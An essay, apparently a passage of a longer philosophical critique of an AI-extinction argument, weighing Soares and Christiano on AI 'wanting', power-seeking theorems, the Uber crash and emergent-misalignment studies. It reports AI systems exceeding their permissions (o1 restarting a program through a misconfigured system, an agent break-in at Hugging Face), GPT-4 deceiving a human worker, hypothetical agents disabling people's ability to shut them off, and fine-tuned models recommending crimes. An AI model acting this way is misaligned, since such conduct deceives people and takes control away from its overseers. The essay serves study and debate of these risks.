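Soares explained the definition with an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out the oranges we put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to describe it as having a goal, even without a theory of what was happening inside it.

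Soares also claimed, with less argument, that the target an AI ends up pursuing may not be the one its trainers had in mind. People evolved desires for food, warmth and admiration because those desires led them to leave more descendants. When people later invented contraception, it became clear that they had been pursuing those things rather than a large number of descendants. An AI trained to overcome obstacles might likewise pursue some mixture of things that had accompanied success in training, and people who tried to switch it off would be another obstacle for it to overcome.

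Yudkowsky and Soares develop the same idea in "Learning to Want", the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's website, AIs will usually come to want things once developers make them capable enough. On this view, training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will favour the habits that make up wanting, even if developers don't deliberately give it wants.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* uses medical research as an example. It suggests that an AI might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease without much persistence if the cure is a simple drug, but that a cure for ageing would almost certainly take an AI that could design its own experiments, decide what it needed to learn and keep going after failures. It also describes a security test of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The testers asked o1 to retrieve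 a hidden piece of text from another computer program, but a fault had kept that program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

We can describe all of this without the word "want". The model had a target, met an obstacle that nobody had planned, and found another route. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib writes about the goals, fears and beliefs of AI systems, but notes that readers can take every such word as a metaphor without weakening his argument. A capable agent that maximises some objective will act as if it had those states.

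Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that knows what its operators meant but isn't guided by that knowledge. They reject the idea that overworked AIs will turn on people out of resentment, because nothing guarantees that an AI will have the emotions behind it. They also reject the picture of an AI that destroys humanity blindly, like a runaway lawnmower, because an AI that is good at predicting the world will know what its operators meant.

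### Christiano's objection

Christiano answered Soares by distinguishing the ability to find means to an end from having an end of one's own. A system that is very good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" might be able to answer for any X. It could describe a good plan for getting more people to use a town's buses, and another for getting fewer people to use them. The system favours neither outcome, and the end comes from whoever asks the question.

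Connect this system to tools that carry out its answers, and it will pursue X despite obstacles. By Soares's definition, it now wants X. But you can change what it wants by typing a different question. Christiano argued that the case for danger depends on people being unable to control what an AI wants, or to find out by testing it. He accused Soares's side of moving between two meanings of the word, in an argument that runs roughly as follows:

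1. An AI that completes a long task keeps steering towards its outcome, so the AI wants that outcome.
2. An AI that wants something will undermine people's tests and safety measures.
3. Therefore, an AI that completes long tasks will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

The first line is true by definition if "wants" means "steers towards when asked". The second is plausible only if the AI has a goal that stays the same when people give it new instructions. No single meaning of "wants" makes both lines true, so the conclusion does not follow.

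Christiano thought AI systems might come to have goals of the more dangerous kind. He expected a system that earned high reward in many different settings to be particularly likely to want reward, or something that usually came with it, and he thought this would become more likely as systems became more capable. He denied that this tendency had much to do with the length of the task. He also asked Soares to name a task that no AI would manage before it began to want things, since otherwise no amount of progress by obedient systems could count against the thesis.

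Soares's defenders replied that he had claimed only that the ability to do long tasks correlates with wanting things, not that the wants would be hidden or beyond control. They agreed that an AI whose aims people could read and set would be much safer, and treated the likelihood of keeping AI that way as a separate question. This reply saves the thesis, but if wanting can be harmless, then learning that future AI will want things is no reason to fear it. A reason for fear requires a further argument that people will lose control over what the AI steers towards.

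This dispute does not help Huemer. Christiano's question-answering system has no desires or goals of its own, yet it can pick out the few actions that lead to a rare outcome, whatever that outcome is. This makes it a clearer counterexample to the third premise than anything Soares describes. Christiano objects to a different step, in which the system ends up pursuing something nobody intended.

### Why somebody has to keep asking

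Soares had already argued that, for hard problems, people could not get the benefit of such a system safely by asking it for a complete plan, then reading the plan and carrying it out themselves. A plan for a long series of biology experiments, for example, would need instructions for every possible sequence of results, which would be too many to write down. Some results would also force the researchers to rethink the whole subject. The only practical plan is to do one experiment, look at the result and think again, so the plan has to include something that does the thinking.

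His critics asked why that something had to want the final outcome. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and every hour a reviewer rates how useful its work looks. Training on those ratings would favour an AI that does whatever will look good within the hour. It might never aim at anything six months away, but the project could still succeed because the reviewers kept the project's goal in mind. Similarly, in many companies a clerk can do the day's filing without caring whether the firm meets its annual target.

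This arrangement might be slower or more expensive than training an AI directly on the final result, and developers who want the fastest progress might not choose it. But it shows that a large organisation can steer towards a distant outcome even if most of its parts don't. We therefore need to say how much of the arrangement counts as "the AI" before we can answer whether it wants something.

### The upturned chessboard

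One critic of Soares pointed out that a chess engine makes excellent long plans but does nothing to stop you from turning the board over. Either the engine wants to win in the behaviourist sense, in which case we can't infer from that kind of wanting how a machine will behave outside its game, or it doesn't, in which case a machine can make long plans without wanting anything.

The usual answer is that a chess engine can steer only within what it can detect and affect. Its input is a list of piece positions and its output is a legal move, so it cannot respond to a table, a hand or an angry opponent. A system with wider access might pursue the same aim differently. If you selected hard enough for an AI that never lost at chess, you might get one that refused to play. Similarly, when Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games was about to lose at *Tetris*, it paused the game and left it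 paused.

This answer accepts the first half of the dilemma, and I see no harm in that.

 Knowing that a machine steers is of little use until we also know what it can perceive and what it can change.

Adding parts to a system can also extend what it resists. Suppose someone gives the engine a camera, a robotic arm and a program that puts the pieces back whenever they leave their squares. If you turn this board over, the arm will set it up again. The engine hasn't changed and still has no information about tables, but the whole system now resists one way of stopping the game. Similarly, a pocket calculator pursues nothing, but someone could build it into a guided missile. A language model that only answers questions can be part of a larger system that wants something in the behaviourist sense, if the surrounding software repeatedly prompts it for ways to get closer to the same outcome and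 acts on the answers.

People can be part of the larger system too, though stories about AI often omit them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari tells one in which GPT-4 needed to pass an online test designed to keep machines out, and pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that his version closely follows OpenAI's own, which omits the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Those people did some of the steering that the story credits to the model. The worker was still deceived, so the omission matters more for judging what GPT-4 could do by itself than what the combination could do.

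### The dispute and the agents of 2026

Soares and Christiano were arguing about systems that could not yet do long tasks well. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They run tests, find out why their first approach failed and try another. An agent that keeps doing this for several hours wants, in the behaviourist sense, to make the software work. As AI systems have become more capable, they have also shown more of this kind of wanting, as Soares expected.

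But the same model will repair a database for one user and plan a holiday for another. Its target usually changes with the prompt, as we would expect from Christiano's account, and models have completed long tasks without an ambition that lasts from one job to the next. Soares's thesis holds mainly because he counts a temporary target supplied by the prompt as a want, which makes the thesis easier to defend and less alarming than it first appeared.

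The two sides had not agreed on a test that could settle the matter. One participant predicted, with 70 per cent confidence, that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. He added that systems basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could probably do this. Others objected that nobody knew how to measure how tool-like a system was. Without a way to tell a tool from a system with aims of its own, a good AI novel could not have settled the question.

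A more useful test is whether agents pursue goals that their instructions did not set. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that they sometimes do, or at least that they will use means nobody approved. A prompt may set the goal without restricting how the agent reaches it. That makes Christiano's picture less reassuring, although taking a forbidden shortcut on an assigned task does not show that an agent has a lasting goal of its own.

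In 2023, some critics of Soares argued that people could control the agents of the time because people had designed the surrounding software and could read the agents' intermediate goals in the text they produced. They expected this case for optimism to weaken if developers came to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for an agent's abilities. Developers have since come to rely on it much more, beginning with models such as o1.

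### What training selects for

If a system can steer without desires, the central question is what it steers towards. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering, and note that steering has a freedom prediction lacks, because a system's skill doesn't determine its target. Two excellent forecasters should agree about tomorrow's weather, but two excellent chess programs will play very different moves if one was built to win and the other to lose as quickly as possible.

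The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* gives a reason to expect harmless targets. An animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so evolution built all of its abilities around survival. AI engineers instead keep the weights, network designs and training methods that perform well on the tasks they care about. A network that did nothing to preserve itself could still score perfectly on those tasks, and its developers would copy it for that reason.

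This is a good argument against assuming that AI systems will cling to existence as animals do, but it is less reassuring about persistence. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* that some AI systems have acted a bit lazy, and that the companies retrained them to push harder. They think a tendency to do useful work is difficult to separate from a tendency to persevere, and that separating them will be more difficult for harder tasks. A developer who selects for finished work will therefore select for some ability to get past obstacles, whether or not anyone wants the system to treat people as obstacles.

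An AI's good behaviour so far is only partial evidence about the target it is steering toward. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that an AI that mostly does what people want during training might not do so if it became more capable. He compared this to contraception. Before people could reliably separate sex from childbirth, an observer could not easily have told whether evolution had made them want sex or descendants. But we cannot infer from this analogy how far an AI's target will differ from the intended one. Developers can deliberately inspect a network, test it in unusual situations and retrain it, which evolution could not do.

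Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that once companies have built a smart and persistent AI, the outcome depends on what it steers towards. They expect it to steer towards something strange, with human extinction as a side effect. Someone who thinks that training usually produces roughly the intended target can accept their account of steering but reject that prediction. A machine can follow a narrow path without a desire if it has a criterion that favours the next step and enough skill to apply it, so Huemer's third premise would not help either side.

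## Whether plans made for other ends tend to be lethal

A machine with a criterion and enough skill can follow a narrow path, but no developer trains an AI to kill everyone. Unless someone deliberately misuses it, a machine without desires could cause extinction only while steering towards some other outcome. The likelihood of this depends on how many of the plans that would achieve that outcome would also kill everyone.

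The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people telling a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to test its drugs. Thorstad (2026) quotes the story in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and doubts that a capable AI would pursue its instructions so crudely. Others think very ambitious goals typically require plans like this.

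### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger makes the most general claim of this kind in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He says that a random plan for achieving some extremely ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone, whether or not an agent produced it. He imagines drawing the plan from all those that could be written in an existing formal language, such as a programming language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn.

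Huemer's second premise is about all possible sequences of actions, whereas Bensinger counts only those that succeed. Bayes' rule connects the two counts:

odds that a successful plan is lethal = odds that any plan is lethal × (success rate of lethal plans ÷ success rate of other plans).

Huemer's premise makes the first term on the right very small. Bensinger's argument depends on the ratio in brackets, which is large if plans that kill people by seizing resources and removing threats are much more likely to succeed than plans that don't.

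Suppose that lethal plans are a million times rarer than other plans. If they are also a billion times more likely to achieve the goal, successful lethal plans will outnumber successful harmless ones by a thousand to one. If they are only a hundred times more likely to achieve it, about one successful plan in 10,000 will be lethal. Bensinger's weighting toward short plans also matters. If each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of coming up, a plan with 20 extra digits of instructions for seizing resources would be about a million times less likely to come up than the same plan without them.

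The ratio also depends on the goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the milk. Bensinger's claim is about very difficult goals, and he gives no way to tell how difficult a goal must be before most successful plans are lethal.

### The charge of circularity

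One reader found Bensinger's claim plausible but complained that the argument was mostly circular. He expected the shortest successful plans to amount to running a suspicious program on a large group of computers and doing whatever it recommended. The program would be an extremely intelligent AI, which would do the damage. Someone who doubts that such an AI would be dangerous therefore has no reason to think the plan would be.

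Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation. In his view, most short plans that succeed at a hard enough task kill us, and it is a detail whether they do so by building an AI or an AI that builds another. He also had a practical reason to talk about dangerous actions instead of dangerous programs, which is that people who think of a dangerous program tend to picture a lion that is safe as long as it stays in its cage. If the actions are dangerous, people can do just as much harm by carrying out a plan that a machine has only recommended.

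The practical point is good, but it doesn't answer the objection. If most short plans work by starting an AI, they are lethal only if that AI pursues something lethal, which sceptics dispute. Bensinger could avoid the problem by counting only plans that spell out every physical action, but such plans would be enormously long, and nobody has a sample of them to examine. The reader who raised the objection also expected the plans to end in world takeover, but not necessarily in everyone's death.

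### Planners that do not draw at random

Other readers objected that real systems do not draw plans at random. People's plans look nothing like a random selection from everything that would work. You can describe any planner as drawing at random if you make some plans far more probable than others, but the description is uninformative until you say which plans are more probable.

Bensinger's defenders answered that human plans reflect a particular biology and culture, which a neural network lacks. His critics replied that language models learn from human writing, and so pick up much of how people plan. Thorstad tried Russell's story on GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours,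 it refused.

A chatbot's reply is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do, but it does suggest that language models most readily produce ordinary human plans. This is less reassuring if developers train a system mainly by rewarding success, or if the system searches through a vast number of plans and keeps whichever scores best. The more strongly a process selects for success alone, the closer it comes to Bensinger's thought experiment.

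### An agent with random desires

Gallow draws desires at random, rather than plans as Bensinger does, and works out what a perfectly rational agent with those desires would do. He challenges Bostrom's thesis that many different goals call for the same means. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

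His imaginary agent is called Sia. A function D gives every possible world W, meaning a complete way for things to turn out, a number D(W) that is higher the better W satisfies her desires. If P_A(W) is the probability that Sia gives to W on the supposition that she does A, the expected utility of A is

Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

added up over all the worlds. She chooses the act with the highest total. Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected score, that scores are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that one world's score provides no information about another's. Nothing here requires Sia to feel anything. A machine that ranked outcomes by a formula would behave in the same way.

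In a choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. She would therefore choose to exterminate humanity half the time if the only alternative were a harmless act such as dancing. But a real agent has a huge number of options, so the probability that it chooses any particular one can be tiny. With three options, Gallow can guarantee only that each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, and this guaranteed minimum halves with every option added.

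One of his examples shows how a tendency can emerge from random desires. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose that there are five prizes, that she knows what they are, and that their scores all come from the same bell curve. Given any two prizes, she is equally likely to prefer either one. But she will take the first prize only if she prefers it to all four of the others, which has a probability of 1/5. The probability that she waits on the first day is therefore 4/5, and with 100 prizes it would be 99/100, even though she has no desire to wait as such.

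Gallow concludes that Sia is biased towards choices that allow her more choices later, and towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average over good and bad outcomes, so it is seldom extreme, whereas a nearly certain outcome may be exactly what she wants. The effect can be small. In his example with three acts, her chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

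Sia's remaining bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can choose between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but changing them would make her choose the first prize. Changing them leads to one possible world, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two. If the three worlds' scores come from the same bell curve, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources, the other items on Bostrom's list. A preference for having more choices later can make an agent reckless. In another example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she survives. If she chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play, other things being equal, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

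Critics replied that comparing complete plans in pairs is the wrong test, because it doesn't show how likely Sia is to take a particular first step. If 900 of her 1,000 possible plans begin with improving her technology, and she is equally likely to choose any plan, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will begin that way. Gallow's bias towards acts that leave more choices later accounts for this. But new technology may also make the future harder to predict, which would count against improving it, and which effect is larger depends on the decision.

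The critics also doubted that similar worlds would have unrelated scores, since someone who enjoys a week by the sea will probably enjoy eight days there. If Sia's scores are related in this way, being able to push the world further in whatever direction she likes should be more valuable to her, and resources and technology often make that possible. The model may therefore understate how often she would seek resources and technology.

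Gallow grants only for the sake of argument that Sia has desires. He thinks it fair to ask why an intelligent machine couldn't play chess, manage your finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do those things or anything else. Most technology already works without desires, except in a loose, metaphorical sense. He also suspects that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random.

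The doubt about desires makes little difference to his results, because a machine without desires might still rank outcomes by a formula. The doubt about random selection matters more, because nobody chooses an AI's goals at random, whether it has desires or only follows a formula.

### Theorems about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, also study what agents would do under many possible goals, but reach a more worrying conclusion. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, such as the positions in a simple video game. Each state has a reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. A state's power is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards.

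For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state receives 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there receives 2/3 on average, and with three states to choose from it receives 3/4. An agent that has shut down is stuck in one state, so it has less power than one that can still reach others.

Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states to find out how often an optimal agent would choose shutdown. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrates this with Pac-Man, who can either die at once or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. Suppose one of these three outcomes is worth 10 points, another 5 and the third 0. The points can be assigned in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so survival is optimal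 in the other four.

The theorems extend this counting to much larger environments, provided the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. "Most" means most of the shuffles, regardless of how often developers would choose each set of rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

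### Systems that can change targets

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They need only a decision-maker that is retargetable, which means that changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A program can meet this condition without having desires. The setting could be a reward, but it could also be a dial numbered from 1 to 6, on which 1 makes Pac-Man die and the other five numbers keep him alive. A program that ignores its settings and picks one of three outcomes at random also qualifies, because Pac-Man survives in two of them. A program that always picks death does not qualify, because no setting can redirect it.

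The program that picks outcomes at random is very different from the machine in the worked example of Huemer's argument, which picks actions at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. A driver who turns the wheel at random will soon be in a ditch, while one who drives to one random destination after another will keep stopping for petrol, although she never chose a petrol station as a destination.

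A system also needs some skill before anyone can redirect it to a difficult target. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning program called DQN was too poor at exploring to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could direct it to the rooms beyond. A later program, Go-Explore, explores much better and is probably much easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli expect this pattern to continue as training methods improve. They speculate that trained agents will eventually tend to seek power over people, but say their results do not prove this. The results are not worrying if, for example, the AI shares human interests, or if changing its settings affects only its next action and not the final outcome.

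A new prompt is usually enough to retarget a language model. An AI can therefore fit this part of the theory without any lasting goal of its own, as in Christiano's account of a system that answers questions about how to achieve any X. But users do not decide what to ask for by shuffling the possible outcomes. Taking over a power station would not help an AI with the many prompts that ask for a spreadsheet or a holiday plan.

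### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI would cause a catastrophe. Power could be useful for many goals even if few agents pursued it, and many agents could pursue it without permanently taking control from humanity. Thorstad would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A theorem about avoiding shutdown does not show that an AI would give up everything else it valued for power.

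He also objects to the counting method used in the theorems. Suppose that developers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and there are two outside, and the agent can go to any of them and stay there, 98 per cent of the shuffles put the highest reward in Dreamland. By this method, most agents would go there voluntarily, giving developers an easy way to make them harmless.

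The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between different ways of counting sheep. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it undermines the original argument. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't show that an agent will avoid it. The problem resembles Huemer's cube puzzle, in which the probability depended on how you listed the possibilities.

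Even a good way of counting would not settle what a particular agent will do, because an agent acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the values of these acts would rank another act above helping her, but it does not follow that a reasonably decent person will probably harm her.

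This is a good objection to treating the shuffles as a forecast, but it doesn't show that an AI's values will be decent. Thorstad accepts that training might produce values its designers did not intend, and notes that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. He wants evidence that the errors will be large enough to make an AI accept the permanent loss of human control in exchange for something else. GPT-4o's good answers suggest that such errors are avoidable, but an AI can understand what people value without being guided by it.

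### Taking what people need

An older theorem comes closer to describing how a plan for something else might kill people. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad also examines, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximise the regions' total value to it. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever doing so yields resources it can use to gain value elsewhere. If it does care about the region, it will still strip it when it has no better option and the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that anything happening in the region could make to the total.

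Suppose people live in the region, their deaths would reduce the total by 5, and the materials they depend on would add 8 elsewhere. The agent will take the materials. It does not need to hate people or treat their deaths as a goal, and a program without desires could do the same calculation.

Thorstad is not surprised that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The theorem does not show that an AI would give people a low weight, and the AI's designers would presumably try to make it give people a high one. If everyone's death reduced the total by 5,000 instead of 5, the agent would leave the materials where they were. The model is useful mainly because it shows the importance of how much the AI's criterion counts against killing people and how much the AI could gain by taking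 what they need.

### When almost total power is available

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks Gallow and Thorstad have exposed gaps in the argument, but that the idea that agents tend to seek power is still partly right. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities of outcomes. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 60 per cent chance, with the rest split evenly between the other two, and more computing power would raise the 60 to 80. Unless the agent values all three outcomes equally, it is better off with the extra computing power, whichever it prefers. If it values its favourite outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it should accept up to a 25 per cent risk of getting nothing to gain that computing power, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

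Most real choices are less clear-cut, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that in many situations no suitable definition of power can rank all the options, so the general tendency does not predict what the agent will do. He thinks the tendency is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The theory is therefore most relevant to the very capable systems in the standard argument for extinction, and much less relevant to an agent repairing a database.

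A machine that tends to keep its options open will not necessarily tend to kill. If it has people in its power, it can kill them later, but if it kills them now, it may never be able to bring them back. Gallow adds that a world without people might present an agent with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. But people who can still switch the machine off threaten all of its options at once, which gives it a reason to take away that ability, possibly by killing them. Once they are helpless, this reason disappears, and their survival depends on whether, by the machine's criterion, the gain from using their land, energy and materials outweighs any penalty for their deaths.

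Although lethal plans are rare among all plans, Huemer therefore cannot infer that they are rare among plans that achieve very difficult things. Bensinger has not shown that they are common among such plans either. None of the theorems establishes how common they are, because the theorems are about the number of possible goals or rewards, and the answer depends on which goals developers actually give their systems and how those systems search for ways to achieve them.

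## Programming errors and the share of networks that would be lethal

Developers who choose a harmless goal can still make a mistake when they build or train the system to pursue it. Huemer's fourth premise is that such errors are no more likely to produce lethal sequences of actions than any others. This premise is weakest for errors that change a machine's goal but leave its abilities intact.

### The Uber crash

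Huemer's example of a computer failure is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record of what the software did.

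The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. It never recognised her as a person, though Huemer writes on Fake Nous that it did so too late. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It therefore could not work out that she was moving across the road, and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

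The car was about 243 feet from Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet. The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop. It then held off braking for one second because Uber's engineers had added a delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The safety operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

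As Huemer says, nothing here resembles a plan to kill her. The software even had a plan to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. But its planning relied on bad predictions, which make a planner worse at reaching any goal. A car with this fault would also have been bad at chasing a fleeing pedestrian. The crash is therefore good evidence about errors that damage a machine's model of the world, but little evidence about errors in the criterion by which a machine chooses its actions.

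### A flipped sign

An error of that other kind happened at OpenAI, where Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of the early language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human raters chose the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards higher values of

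R = r − β log(π / ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability the original model gives it. The second term penalizes drifting away from ordinary language, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training tends to produce gibberish that scores well.

While the team was reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would have turned the penalty into a bonus for drifting away from ordinary language, and the model would have produced nonsense. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and for the penalty the two reversals cancelled out. In effect, training now maximised −r − β log(π / ρ). Some invented numbers show the difference:

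| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended score | Whole formula reversed | Only the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Offensive and fluent | −2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 10 | −12 | 12 | −8 |

The model produces gibberish if the whole formula changes sign, but offensive text if only the reward does. Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. They call the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep at the time and found out only after training had finished.

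Most errors destroy competence because they disturb the parts that produce it. This one left the model fluent because its fluency came from earlier training and the penalty still preserved it. The reward model scored good continuations above bad ones, so it already contained the information needed to find the worst. One mistake was enough to push every passage towards the same small set of outputs, and no long run of coincidences was needed. Huemer's fourth premise is false for errors like this.

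The example falls far short of extinction. The model wrote about two dozen words at a time, nobody was trying to stop it, and anyone who read the output would have noticed the problem at once. The researchers suggested letting any rater halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. Even in a much more powerful system, a reversed sign need not be lethal, since a program meant to tidy files would only disorganize them.

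Less obvious errors take longer to catch. In the same study, raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. But the model was mostly copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for the posts and 98 per cent for the articles. Raters could work quickly by mainly checking for copying. The error was harmless, but the team didn't catch it while collecting the ratings because the results looked good.

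Testing selects for errors that leave a system working. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 errors disable a machine, and that testing catches 99.99 per cent of those but only half of the rest. About 83 per cent of the remaining errors will then leave the machine competent. So even if nearly all errors are like the fault in the Uber car, the errors in a finished product may not be. Most of them will still be harmless, since few wrong targets would require killing anyone.

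### Emergent misalignment

Mistakes in training data can also change what a model does without making it incoherent. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

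Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such models praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered more than the code.

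In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they made one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, so the training had affected more than its advice about cars.

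Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. This is close to what a flipped sign would do, except that a reversal in one subject spread to others. However, the effect required a lot of bad data. With 6,000 examples in total, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers or three-quarters of the code answers were wrong.

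Later work has confirmed the effect in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports it in every model and subject tested, but only rarely after training on good answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which questions it will later answer badly. These rates come from different questions and judges, so they can't show which model is worst.

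The security-course result is less well established than the effect itself. When Nadaf fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on each version of the code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects.

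### How close harmful behaviour lies

Very small changes to a network can cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced it by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row to a single table of weights. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million weights, but 10,000 numbers are enough to specify such a change. Turner and colleagues also found that a model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent 99 per cent of the time.

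The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Nadaf gave an ordinary model the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Adding this difference to the model's activity made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, while adding a random change of the same size had no such effect. Blocking the recorded difference throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so misalignment may have fallen partly because the model failed to learn anything from the data.

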